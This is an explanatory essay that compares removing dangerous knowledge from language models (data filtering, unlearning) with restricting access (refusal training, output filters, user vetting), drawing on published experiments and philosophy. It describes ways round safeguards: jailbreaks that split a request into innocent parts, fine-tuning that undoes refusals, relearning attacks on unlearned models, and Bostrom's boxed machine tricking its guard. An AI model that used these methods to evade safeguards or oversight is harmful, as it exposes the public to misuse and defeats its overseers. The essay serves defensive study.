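# Removing Dangerous Knowledge from AI Models or Restricting Access to Them: Are These Two Kinds of Safety?

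## Where in an AI system can a dangerous use be stopped?

The most capable language models, which are computer programs that read and write text, can answer questions on almost any subject people have written about, including dangerous ones. An explanation of how a virus becomes more contagious can help a student study for an exam, or help someone who wants to start an epidemic. Developers have two broad responses. One is knowledge removal, which covers any method intended to leave a model without certain knowledge. The other is access restriction, which leaves the knowledge in the model but limits who may use it and on what terms.

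*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022), a book chapter on how developers share AI systems, describes two ways a developer could keep people from using a language model for medical diagnosis. The developer could remove medical text from the training data, or vet users and turn away anyone who hopes to get a diagnosis. Either way, the person looking for a diagnosis doesn't get one. But a model trained without medical text knows little medicine, whereas vetting leaves the model's knowledge intact, so a medical student who passes the vetting can still study with it.

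### How a model comes to know things

Today's language models are neural networks, made up of layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another. The strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. In pre-training, the long first stage of training, the model goes through an enormous body of text and predicts each token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. After a poor prediction, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the same mistake less likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence for policymakers, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

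A model picks up medical facts during training, without anyone entering them. A sentence about a patient with a fever and a stiff neck is easier to predict if the model's weights reflect the usual signs of meningitis, so training adjusts the weights in that direction. *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a post from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, calls the result "a large store of knowledge".

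A model's knowledge of one subject is spread across weights that also serve other subjects, so nobody can simply find and delete what it knows about measles. Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that the way models are organised does not make such removal easy. Models also learn from small traces of a subject in their training data. Rathi and Radford recount that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, learned from English documents containing occasional French phrases, and its makers could still get basic French out of it.

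Pre-training produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but no particular way of behaving. A shorter second stage, post-training, uses example answers and human ratings to make the model follow instructions and behave as the developer wants. The developer then builds a system around the model, with a chat window, usually some safety filters, and sometimes web search. For example, GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system.

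### Hosted and open-weight models

After training, a model's weights are a file. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model or train it further, which is called fine-tuning.

With a hosted model, the developer keeps the weights on servers it controls. Users send requests through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send them. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama models or DeepSeek's R1. Some developers take an intermediate approach, letting customers fine-tune a hosted model without giving them the weights.

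Hosted and open-weight models differ most when something goes wrong. A developer that hosts its model can tighten a filter overnight, bar a user or withdraw a feature. As Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a developer can open a closed model later but cannot reverse an open-weight release. Websites that distribute models can take a dangerous one down, which stops many casual users but does little against someone who already has a copy. Someone who steals a hosted model's weights likewise gets them without any of the hosted service's conditions.

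### Dual-use knowledge and misuse

Misuse, or malicious use, means using a system to cause harm on purpose. Dual-use knowledge can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Anthropic gives two standard examples. Knowledge of virology can help a researcher create a vaccine or an attacker design a pathogen, and knowledge of software flaws can help people fix the flaws or exploit them.

Dual use makes blocking hard because the words of a request often do not reveal its purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a user who asks about the main weaknesses of national plans against biological threats. A public health official or a terrorist might ask this, and the correct answer is the same for both. Shevlane argued that no amount of "how to" information equips people for the good uses alone, because they learn either too little for any use or enough for all of them. Shevlane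 was writing about the release of AI software, but the point holds at least as well for virology.

Medical diagnosis is a milder case, and it is convenient for experiments. Rathi and Radford carried out the filtering half of Shevlane's example, using medicine as a stand-in because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities.

### Five points at which to block a use

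The developer in Shevlane's example has options besides filtering and vetting. The developer can intervene at five points between the training text and the user, and these differ in whether the medical knowledge is still in the model afterwards.

The earliest place to stop a dangerous use is the training data. Data filtering means removing text on a topic before the model learns from it, usually with a keyword list or a classifier, a small model that sorts text into categories. Here the developer would remove medical journals and textbooks and try to keep general biology. The model then lacks the knowledge, to the extent that the filter caught it. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the limits of this approach. Honest scientists need a model to have learned much of the text worth removing. A model may also piece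 together a dangerous capability from harmless material. And a user can restore the missing knowledge by pasting it into the prompt or fine-tuning the model on it.

A developer who has already paid for a training run will not want to start again, and may instead alter the model's weights through unlearning, which is further training meant to delete knowledge the model has acquired. The developer might fine-tune the model on material that overwrites what it learned about medicine while preserving its other abilities. It is doubtful that this really removes the medical knowledge. In one of its experiments, Anthropic found that an unlearning technique had only suppressed the knowledge, which a small amount of fine-tuning restored. Unlearning therefore aims at the same result as filtering but often achieves something weaker. This matters when sorting safeguards by kind, because a method called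 unlearning may leave the knowledge in the model.

The next place to stop a dangerous use is the model's behaviour. In refusal training, a part of post-training, the developer shows the model examples of requests it should decline, or rewards it for declining them. A model trained to decline medical questions would respond to a list of symptoms by suggesting that the user see a doctor, but it would still have its medical knowledge. According to the Frontier Model Forum, current safety training changes "surface-level behaviors" and leaves the underlying capabilities as they were. A capability here means something a model can do if someone makes a reasonable effort to get it to do so. A latent capability is one that the model has but does not show in ordinary use, and elicitation is the process of drawing it out.

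People routinely elicit such capabilities. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse, and many jailbreaks are simple. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a would-be car thief who splits the question of how to start a car without its key into two questions that a mechanic might ask: how to reach the ignition switch and, in a separate conversation, which wires inside it need to touch. Developers train models against known tricks, and newer models resist most of the older ones, but attackers keep finding more. Someone who can fine-tune the model has an easier method, because training it on a few dozen harmful examples is sometimes enough to undo the refusals.

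Filters sit outside the model. An input filter checks a request before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks the answer before it reaches the user. The filter may be a second language model instructed to look for harmful content or a classifier built for the purpose. It may also be a probe, a very simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity as it generates an answer. When a filter detects something, the system can block the answer, end the session or pass the case to a human reviewer. For the developer in the example, a filter that recognises descriptions of symptoms would catch many requests for a diagnosis, but it would also catch some requests from novelists. Filtering too leaves the medical knowledge in the model, and users may get around it with the car thief's method of splitting a task into innocent pieces.

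The last place to stop a dangerous use is the check on who the user is, the vetting in Shevlane's example. The knowledge remains in the model on purpose, because the people who pass the check need it. For example, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes generally available models whose safeguards block most cybersecurity work, and three tiers of access with lighter blocking for security professionals who qualify. The gatekeeper is the person, company or government that decides who qualifies, and it need not be the developer. In June 2026 OpenAI restricted its new model GPT-5.6 Sol at the request of the US administration, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). A gatekeeper can also delay a general release. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced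 AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

Most developers of hosted models use several of these safeguards at once, so that one catches what another misses. According to the Frontier Model Forum, in mid-2025 they relied more on the later ones than on filtering or unlearning, because they could implement and assess the later ones more reliably.

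That preference assumes that the developer hosts the model. Filters and user checks run on the developer's servers, so a person who downloads the weights can run the model without them. Refusal training is built into the weights, but the new owner can remove it by fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues point out that fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes a good deal of computing power and skill, so they see the danger there mainly in well-resourced actors. But a single such actor could remove the refusal training and release the modified copy for anyone to use. Only a change to what the model knows has much chance of surviving release, which is why *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering training data, presents the method as a safeguard for open-weight models in particular.

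### The question and three claims about it

Data filtering and unlearning try to change what a model knows. Refusal training, filters and user checks leave that knowledge in place and restrict what the model outputs or who can use it. Are these two kinds of safety, or do they differ only in degree?

One view is that the approaches differ in kind. A model without medical knowledge can't reveal it under pressure, whereas a model that withholds the knowledge can. But a determined person can teach medicine to the first model, and can trick or steal the second. If both safeguards only increase the time and money an attacker must spend, the difference may be one of degree.

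Another claim is that restricting access leaves the capability intact and moves the risk to whoever controls access. Shevlane anticipated part of this, acknowledging the "obvious criticism" that restricted access centralises power in developers' hands, and suggested that governments or independent bodies could set the rules. Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers choose and how they test them. Amodei offers this as a reason for careful development, but it also describes how much depends on the developer's competence and good faith.

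The remaining claim is that AI has been safe so far mainly because it was immature. The argument that a system is safe because it is not capable enough to cause the harm in question is called an inability argument, and developers have acted on it. OpenAI at first released only the smaller versions of GPT-2, believing they were less open to misuse, for instance because they wrote less convincing fake news. Shevlane pointed out that the smaller versions were also worse at everything else. If disasters were scarce in those years mainly because models were weak, that scarcity is poor evidence for either knowledge removal or access restriction. The real test of both would then come with models that are capable enough to work out what their training data left out, or valuable enough that people would go to great trouble to steal them.

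## Are removing knowledge and restricting access different kinds of safety?

Whether the two approaches differ in kind depends on what it means for a model to be capable of something. Testing whether a model succeeds at a task can mislead us about its capability. The model may fail because the prompt was clumsy or because its training makes it refuse, and then succeed when someone asks differently. It may also succeed without having the capability, as when a model that has memorised last year's chemistry exam does well on that exam but badly on this year's.

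### Ability and opportunity

Philosophers have faced the same problem with human abilities. A pianist can play the piano even while sitting at the dinner table, whereas a toddler who hits three right notes by luck can't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) sets out the best-known attempt at a definition, the conditional analysis, which holds that a person has the ability to do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. But a good golfer sometimes tries to sink an easy putt and misses, so some later versions require only that the person succeed in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations.

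A language model may not try to do things in the way a pianist does, but a weaker, behavioural sense of trying is enough for testing. In this sense, a model is trying to add two numbers if its answer changes when the numbers change but stays the same when only the wording does. The model can add if, under some prompt and settings, it reliably gets the sum right when it is trying. The model that memorised the chemistry exam fails an equivalent test because it repeats the old answer when the quantities in the question change. A model that usually refuses can still pass, because it has to succeed only under some conditions, and a jailbreak may provide them.

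The encyclopedia also distinguishes general abilities from specific ones. A trained tennis player who stands at the service line with a racquet and ball has both the skill and the opportunity to serve. The same player, miles from any court and without a racquet, still has the general ability to serve but not the specific one. On one view the encyclopedia describes, the player has lost only an opportunity.

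Removing knowledge aims to take away a model's general ability to do something, while restricting access aims to take away a user's opportunity to draw on that ability. In Shevlane's example of medical diagnosis, a model trained without medical text lacks the ability, like someone who never learned to serve in tennis. The full model has the ability, but a user who fails the vetting can't use it, so for that user the model is like a trained player without a racquet.

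The encyclopedia uses "ability" only for agents and says that objects have dispositions, such as a glass's fragility. The distinction between removing knowledge and restricting access doesn't depend on whether a model is an agent, because dispositions also persist when nothing triggers them. Vetter's *Are Abilities Dispositions?* (2019) gives the example of a vase that remains fragile inside its bubble wrap.

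The encyclopedia also distinguishes narrow abilities, which depend only on a person's internal make-up, from wide abilities, which depend on the surroundings as well. Two exact duplicates therefore have the same narrow abilities wherever they are. Models, unlike people, are routinely duplicated. If someone copies a hosted model's weights to another machine, the copy has all the narrow capabilities of the original but none of the checks on users. A copy of a filtered model still lacks whatever the filter kept out. This suggests a practical way to classify a safeguard, which is to ask whether it would still be there if the weights were on a stranger's computer.

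### Boxing and stunting

Nick Bostrom made a similar distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more intelligent than people. John Danaher's summary of the relevant chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies describes two of Bostrom's methods for limiting what such a machine can do. Boxing confines the machine, which might mean putting it in a shielded room, cutting it off from the internet or, in the extreme case, letting it answer only yes or no through a text terminal. Stunting makes the machine itself less capable by giving it slow hardware, little memory or a narrow range of data, such as only facts about peptide chemistry.

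Boxing resembles restricting access and stunting resembles removing knowledge, so some of Bostrom's doubts about them carry over. A stunted machine may be too limited to be useful, or still intelligent enough to overcome its limits. Even a narrow set of data may contain clues to many other things. The weak point of a box is its human guard, whom a clever enough machine could trick into letting it out.

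But Bostrom was worried about the machine itself. The box was meant to contain a dangerous agent, whereas a check on users is meant to stop dangerous people from getting access. A model that could help someone make a pathogen can be stolen even if it never tries to escape. The people who want access may have money, patience and help from an insider, and making the model well-behaved does not reduce that threat. Stunting applies more fully to misuse by people, since a model that really lacks the knowledge can neither use it nor pass it on.

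Bostrom classed both boxing and stunting as capability control, and contrasted them with motivation selection, which means giving the machine goals that suit its makers. Refusal training is closer to motivation selection, which partly explains why it is hard to classify as either removing knowledge or restricting access. Grace's *Superintelligence 13* (2014), a reading-group guide to the same chapter, suggests that capability control mostly buys time, because a less careful developer can build an unconstrained system in the meantime. Filtering and vetting also mostly buy time, since each protects people from one model but not from the next developer's.

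### Abilities that are present but masked

A crystal glass stuffed with styrofoam is still fragile, even though it won't break when struck. Philosophers say that the styrofoam masks the glass's fragility. An output filter similarly masks a model's capability from outside the model. Even if the filter never made a mistake, the model would still be capable of producing the blocked text, although the model and filter together would not.

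Refusal training is harder to classify because it changes the weights. It looks like knowledge removal by the test of the stranger's computer, since a stolen copy also refuses. But the model still has the ability under the conditional analysis, because the training changes how often it attempts a harmful task and has little effect on how well it performs when it tries.

Suppose a model's refusals were perfect, so that nothing anyone did could get it to attempt a dangerous task. The philosopher Keith Lehrer describes a similar case in humans. Someone has a pathological aversion to red sweets, perhaps because they look like drops of blood. This person would take one if they chose to, but they cannot bring themselves to choose it. The example counts against the simple conditional analysis, which holds that people are able to do whatever they would do if they chose to, because psychological obstacles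 can undermine an ability just as external ones can. By the same reasoning, a model with perfect refusals would have lost the capability in every sense that matters for misuse. Actual refusal training is far from perfect, since a little fine-tuning can undo it.

The philosopher Randolph Clarke has an objection that also applies to filters. If something would stop me whenever I tried to act, and I have no say over it, then in an ordinary sense I am unable to act, whatever skills I have. Filters are this sort of obstacle for the customer of a hosted model, but someone who holds the weights can run the model without them. Anyone who reports that a safeguard has taken a capability away should therefore specify from whom.

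Unlearning raises the same difficulty in a form researchers can test. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second model of the same design, the "oracle", on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the oracle's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. Judging by those outputs, neither model knew Korean. But when the researchers fine-tuned both on Korean text, the formerly bilingual model learned Korean much faster. They found the same pattern in arithmetic, where addition and subtraction were the skills to keep and multiplication and division were the skills to remove.

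Enough fine-tuning would teach either model Korean, so the evidence that the knowledge was there all along is the difference in speed. Lee and colleagues also trained a model with random starting weights to copy the oracle, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. Two models with matching behaviour can therefore differ in latent capability, depending on their starting weights. The language models were tiny by current standards, at 100 million weights, and Korean is a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Still, the experiment makes it hard to accept good behaviour in testing as proof that knowledge is gone.

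Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, distinguish removing information from a model from suppressing it in the model's outputs, and call these "fundamentally different goals". They also warn against assuming that removing data removes the related ability. A developer could delete every copyrighted picture of Spiderman before training, and the model might still draw something very like Spiderman, because models generalise beyond the examples they have seen. Filtering text out of the training data therefore removes an ability only if the model has no other way to acquire it.

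### Is it only a difference of degree?

A critic could accept all of this and still deny that the distinction matters for safety. In cases of misuse, harm comes from what a person does with a model, and that person faces much the same obstacle whether the model lacks an ability or they lack access to it. Enough effort overcomes either one. If a filter and a gate each add a million dollars to the cost of an attack, the critic could ask why they should count as two kinds of safety.

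Further experiments by Lee and colleagues support the critic, because they turn the difference between suppressed and absent knowledge into a dial. The researchers start from an unlearned model with weights θ, damage it by mixing in random noise N, and train the damaged copy to behave as the model did before the damage. The damaged weights are

(1 − α)θ + αβN

where β sets the strength of the noise and α runs from 0 to 1. At α = 0 the weights are untouched and the knowledge is merely suppressed. At α = 1 nothing of the old weights survives, so the training starts from scratch. Intermediate settings trade resistance to relearning against computing cost. At its strongest setting, the method matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60 to 80% of the computing. Whether a model "has" a piece of knowledge is not always a yes-or-no matter, and developers can buy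 more or less of its absence.

The critic is right that both methods work by making misuse harder, but two safeguards that are equally hard to defeat can fail in very different ways. Anyone who wants to misuse a filtered model must supply the missing knowledge, which takes expertise that few people have, and the next person must do it again unless the first one shares the result. Once someone steals a full model, everyone who later receives a copy gets the capability with no further work. Restricting access therefore has to stop the most capable thief who tries, while filtering has to stop the ordinary misuser.

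The two approaches also differ in how much damage a single failure can do. When a developer restricts access, admitting one dishonest user does limited damage, but losing control of the weights ends the protection against everyone at once. Data filters always miss some documents, but no single event at the developer's offices would give every user the knowledge that was filtered out. The nearest equivalent would be an expert retraining an open-weight model on the missing material and publishing the result.

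Access restrictions can be the easiest safeguard to repair or the hardest, depending on how they fail. The developer can bar a dishonest user overnight, but nobody can recall stolen weights, or a released model whose filter missed something. Excessive caution is easier to reverse when it comes from restricting access than from removing knowledge. A developer who turned away an honest virologist can change the decision in a minute, while one who filtered out too much biology has to train the model further.

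The critic compares average costs, which don't reflect any of these differences. A small calculation shows how much they can matter.

### A worked example

Every number in this example is invented. Suppose that 200 people want to use a model to cause a disaster. The developer puts the full model behind a gate that lets 1% of them through, and 5% of those who reach the full model succeed. On average two people pass the gate, so the expected number of successes is 2 × 0.05 = 0.1. But with probability t the weights leak and all 200 people reach the full model, which gives 200 × 0.05 = 10 expected successes. Overall, the expected number is

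0.1(1 − t) + 10t

The alternative is a filtered model that anyone may download. All 200 people get it, but only 0.2% are expected to succeed, which gives 0.4 expected successes. A leak would make no difference, because the weights are already public. The developer could also combine the two measures by restricting access to the filtered model.

| Arrangement | Expected successes, no leak | Expected successes after a leak | Overall, at t = 2% |
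|---|---|---|---|
| Full model behind a gate | 0.1 | 10 | 0.298 |
| Filtered model open to all | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Filtered model behind a gate | 0.004 | 0.4 | 0.012 |

At a 2% chance of a leak, the gate does better than the filter, and about two thirds of its remaining risk (0.2 out of 0.298) comes from the leak. Perfect vetting would not reduce that 0.2, so better security for the weights would help more than stricter vetting. The gate and the filter are equal when the chance of a leak, t, is about 3%, and nobody can estimate t precisely enough to tell 2% from 3%.

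These estimates depend most on the assumption that the failures are independent. The figure of 0.1 comes from multiplying the chance of getting past the gate by the chance of succeeding afterwards. But someone cunning enough to deceive a gatekeeper is probably a better attacker too. If 25% of the people who slip through succeed, instead of 5%, the gate's overall figure rises to about 0.7 and the filter becomes the safer option. The figure of 0.012 for both measures together is even less reliable, because it depends on the assumption that people who can get past the gate or steal the weights are no better than anyone else at restoring the missing knowledge.

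One of the 200 people might also retrain the open filtered model and post the result. This would be much like a leak, because the others would no longer need the skill to retrain the model themselves. If the chance of this happening is 2%, the filtered model's expected total rises from 0.4 to about 0.59, roughly twice the figure for the gate.

When a single success would start a pandemic, the relevant measure is the chance of at least one success, not the average. If we assume each person's success is independent, that chance is about 11% for the gated model and 33% for the filtered one, and the two would be equal only if t rose to about 26%. Most of the gate's expected harm comes from a rare leak followed by about ten successes. For harms that add up, such as fraud, the averages in the table are the better guide.

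The example ignores lost benefits. Filtering makes a model less useful to every honest biologist, while gating affects only those who fail the vetting or never apply. If the model is both filtered and gated, a vetted virologist gets a model that knows little virology, which defeats much of the purpose of vetting, even though this combination looks best in the table.

### Is safety a property of models at all?

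The researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, that the model is usually the wrong place to look for safety. They say that, with a few exceptions, whether a use is safe depends on context the model doesn't have.

Narayanan and Kapoor's clearest example is phishing. A phishing email may tell someone about an urgent deadline and ask them to click on a link. The text is ordinary, and the model never sees the malicious web page behind the link, so it could refuse all phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. On biological weapons, they wrote that the information was already on the internet and that the hard parts were obtaining materials, growing cultures and spreading the result. Most questions that came up during this work would concern ordinary synthetic biology. They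 concluded that defences belong mainly where attacks arrive, for example in the scanners that check incoming email.

This is a powerful argument against relying on refusals, which require the model to evaluate each request. It applies less to knowledge removal, because a model without knowledge of virology can't help with it in any context. But Narayanan and Kapoor's example implies that the developer would have to remove all of bioengineering to be sure that the model couldn't help a bioterrorist. Access restriction addresses the argument differently, since a gatekeeper can learn things about users that their prompts don't reveal. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves count monitoring as a possible safety advantage of closed models. An investigator who can read hundreds of queries from one account has far more information than a model that receives one request.

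Narayanan and Kapoor's examples mostly involve a model that produces text for a person to use elsewhere. Their argument is weaker for an agent that picks the victim, writes the email, takes over the account and copies the data, because the model can then see much of the context. Their essay says that testers should give early warning of automated attacks like this. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket statements either way don't help. Cullen's position is more defensible, and Narayanan and Kapoor's own exceptions point towards it. They accept, for instance, that models should refuse to produce sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them.

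Narayanan and Kapoor want assessments to measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people can already do without it. The worked example leaves out what misusers could do without a model. Suppose they would succeed 0.1% of the time, half the filtered model's rate of 0.2%. The people turned away at the gate would then succeed at that rate too, and counting them raises the gated figure from about 0.3 to about 0.49, which is worse than the filtered model's 0.4.

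### Separate limits on capability and access

If the model and its surroundings both matter, regulators could set a limit on each, as Toh and Jain (2026) propose in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. Their Capability Boundary is the highest level of capability and autonomy that anyone should build or deploy. For each level below that, their Accessibility Boundary sets how widely and on what conditions people may have access.

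In their notation, X is the breadth of access to a system, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anyone may download it anonymously). Two rules apply:

C ≤ C_max and X ≤ B(C, A, D, S)

Here C is the system's capability, A its autonomy, D how serious the consequences could be in its field of use, and S an indicator of its intended use and demonstrated safety. The permitted breadth B may never rise when capability, autonomy or potential consequences increase, or fall when demonstrated safety improves. In practice, Toh and Jain sort systems into three tiers: models for learning, which can have open weights; models for research, with registration and monitoring that tighten as capability rises; and frontier systems, for vetted organisations only. Each system goes into the most restrictive tier that any of the four measures indicates, so a developer can't get a powerful model into the open tier by calling it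 educational.

Toh and Jain argue that neither a ceiling on capabilities nor access rules are enough alone. A ceiling would leave everything below it open to everyone, including capabilities that are harmless for most people to have but dangerous for a few. If there were only access rules, approved users could run systems that nobody should run.

The Capability Boundary caps how powerful a system may be overall, while data filtering removes one subject and tries to leave the rest intact. Knowledge removal would enter Toh and Jain's scheme mainly through S. They would allow wider access to a system whose safeguards survive attempts to fine-tune them away, and removed knowledge should be harder to restore by fine-tuning than refusals are to remove. A developer might therefore filter a model's training data so that it can release the model more widely.

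The two limits are less separate in the formulas than the definitions suggest. Toh and Jain set B to zero at the Capability Boundary, so the ceiling is the point at which permitted access runs out, and one curve could express both limits. But the limits exist for different reasons. The access rules exist because some people would misuse a capable system. Toh and Jain concede that weights leak and that some developers will publish regardless, so the tiers can make the spread of frontier systems rarer and more expensive but can't end it. They take the ceiling from a companion proposal about the point beyond which people can no longer control a system. That is Bostrom's worry about the machine itself, and vetting users would not address it.

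## Can training leave dangerous knowledge out of a model?

Knowledge removal improves on refusal training only if the missing knowledge is hard to put back. Developers can filter the training data or apply unlearning to a finished model, which costs far less. Filtering is also more expensive to correct, because fixing a mistake in the filter requires another training run. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, dismissed filtering as impractical because training datasets are so large, and instead asked whether unlearning deletes knowledge or only hides it.

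### Telling deletion from concealment

Researchers can test whether knowledge was deleted or only hidden by briefly retraining the model on related material and measuring how fast the knowledge returns. Lee and colleagues did this with Korean, using a second model that had never been trained on Korean for comparison. Developers of large models rarely have such a comparison model. Without one, they can't easily tell whether knowledge that returns after 500 training steps (small adjustments to the weights) was hidden or newly learned.

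Deeb and Roger got round this by retraining on one set of facts and testing on another. Their definition of deletion starts from a fact nobody could guess. The World Health Organization dates from 1948, but 1949 would be just as plausible. If unlearning has fully deleted the date, the weights should look the same as they would have if the true answer had been 1949, apart from random variation in training. In symbols,

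I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ the weights after the original training and U the unlearning process. I stands for mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this for a real language model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by experiment. They collect facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated twentieth-century events, and apply unlearning to all of them. Then they retrain the model on four fifths of the facts and test it on the rest. The retraining material doesn't contain the test answers, so if the score recovers, the answers must have stayed in the weights after unlearning.

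This logic fails if learning some of the facts does help a model answer questions about the others. To check for this, Deeb and Roger invented random birthdays for random names. A model not previously trained on any of them was trained on four fifths and then tested on the rest. It scored at most 31%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

### Early unlearning mostly hid knowledge

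Deeb and Roger tested three kinds of unlearning, mainly on a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters (weights). One method runs training in reverse on the unwanted text, so the model becomes less likely to produce it, while training normally on other text. Another, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), disrupts the model's internal activity when it processes the unwanted text. The third trains the model on wrong answers.

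The facts included historical dates, general knowledge and questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of background knowledge related to weapons and cyberattacks. Its questions are meant to be a harmless proxy for dangerous knowledge. Deeb and Roger considered only versions of each method that reduced the model's accuracy on other subjects by no more than 5%.

All three methods lowered the scores, although training on wrong answers did so less. Retraining on 628 questions then brought the scores on the remaining questions back to at least 88% of what the original model achieved after the same retraining. That ratio slightly overstates the recovery, because some guesses are correct. If the original model scored 64%, a model that knew nothing would still reach 39% of that score by guessing. But 88% is far above what guessing would produce, so most of the knowledge had remained in the model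 after unlearning. More forceful unlearning didn't prevent the recovery. In one experiment with RMU, the model's accuracy on other subjects fell to 25%, and retraining still recovered most of the dates.

The results were different for the invented birthdays, which Deeb and Roger had to teach the model by fine-tuning before they could delete them. For two of the three methods, less than 35% came back. Knowledge from a brief fine-tuning is apparently easier to erase than knowledge from pre-training, so an experimenter who teaches a model made-up facts and then deletes them will overestimate how well unlearning works.

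Other researchers reached a similar conclusion using an attack that suppresses certain patterns in an unlearned model's internal activity without changing its weights, according to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026). The attack raised the model's score on the biology part of WMDP to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. The researchers concluded that unlearning was about as fragile as ordinary safety training, since both mainly obscure knowledge.

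### Newer methods recover less, at least on this test

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for these failures and a partial remedy. A model represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers. Across texts on an unwanted subject, these lists vary mostly along a few dominant directions shared by many texts, and the remaining variation is spread thinly over many minor directions. Xiao and colleagues found that unlearning changed the lists mainly along the dominant directions, and that retraining often reversed more than 90% of the change there.

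A simplified mathematical model of training suggests why. The fraction of a change that retraining reverses is roughly

1 − exp(−cσ²T)

where σ² is the amount of variation along the direction in question, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a positive constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variation therefore takes a hundred times as many steps to recover equally far.

Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), leaves the dominant directions out of the calculation, so the deletion acts on the minor ones. MCU modifies other methods and does little on its own. It worked best when combined with two techniques that Filip Sondej and Yushi Yang published in 2025. MLP Breaking pushes part of the model's internal activity on unwanted text away from its original values, and Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) removes the most common patterns from each weight update. Xiao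 and colleagues ran Deeb and Roger's test on Llama 3.1, again with 8 billion parameters. In the table, 25% is the score expected from guessing.

| Method | Biology, after unlearning | Biology, after retraining | Cyber, after unlearning | Cyber, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 64.0% | – | 57.6% | – |
| RMU | 26.7% | 49.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9% | 58.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% |
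| MLP Breaking + CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 22.8% | 26.4% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

With all three techniques together, the model's biology score after retraining was close to guessing, while its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 65.1% to 64.5%. This is a big change from 2024, and it shows that unlearning does not always fail Deeb and Roger's test.

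However, passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. Deeb and Roger warned that it could miss hidden knowledge if unlearning concealed each fact in a different part of the model, because reviving some facts would then not revive the others. Xiao and colleagues say the minor directions store information specific to individual examples, so their method may have deleted the facts, or it may have hidden them one by one in a way the test can't detect. Testing the model with jailbreaks, which they leave to future work, might help to show which happened.

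Lee and colleagues' distillation method trains a partly randomised copy of the model to imitate the version that has undergone unlearning. There is better reason to think this method really deletes knowledge, because it destroys much of the old network. But at its strongest it takes more than half as much compute as training again from scratch, so a developer might as well consider filtering the training data instead.

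### Filtering out whole documents

*Deep Ignorance* is the most thorough public test of filtering. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models of the same design from scratch. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific and instructional material. Only the filtering differed, so any gap between the models must come from what the filter removed or from chance variation between training runs.

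The filter targeted background knowledge relevant to biological threats, again with WMDP as the proxy. Because it had to search more than 400 million documents, the researchers designed a first stage that needed very little computation. They used a language model to extract characteristic terms from 24,453 scientific papers on the subject, producing a list of about 6,000. A simple program then searched every document for these terms and cleared those with fewer than two, which made up more than 90% of the total.

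The same keywords can appear in a paper on dangerous pathogens and a leaflet on washing vegetables, so the second stage passes the flagged documents to a classifier, a small language model that the researchers had fine-tuned on labelled examples. Documents whose subject it classifies as harmless go back into the training data. Running the classifier took an estimated 0.83% of the computing needed to train the main model.

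O'Brien and colleagues compared two filters. The strong filter discarded every document the keyword list flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in the final stage. The weak filter did the same in the main stage but used the classifier in the final stage, where it discarded only 4.96%. The researchers repeated a little of the remaining text in training to replace what they had removed.

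Measuring the effect took care, because a model can do well on a multiple-choice test without knowing the subject. Always picking the longest answer, for example, scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP. The researchers dropped the questions that other language models could answer from the options alone. They also built a second version of the test in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

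The filtered models did no better than chance on that second version. On the multiple-choice version, they scored much lower than the unfiltered model but slightly higher than a model treated with circuit breaking, a leading post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes dangerous text. Tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge showed little or no damage. In a shorter account of *Deep Ignorance*, the researchers report a slight loss of general knowledge under the strong filter. They were surprised that removing about a tenth of the training documents did so little harm.

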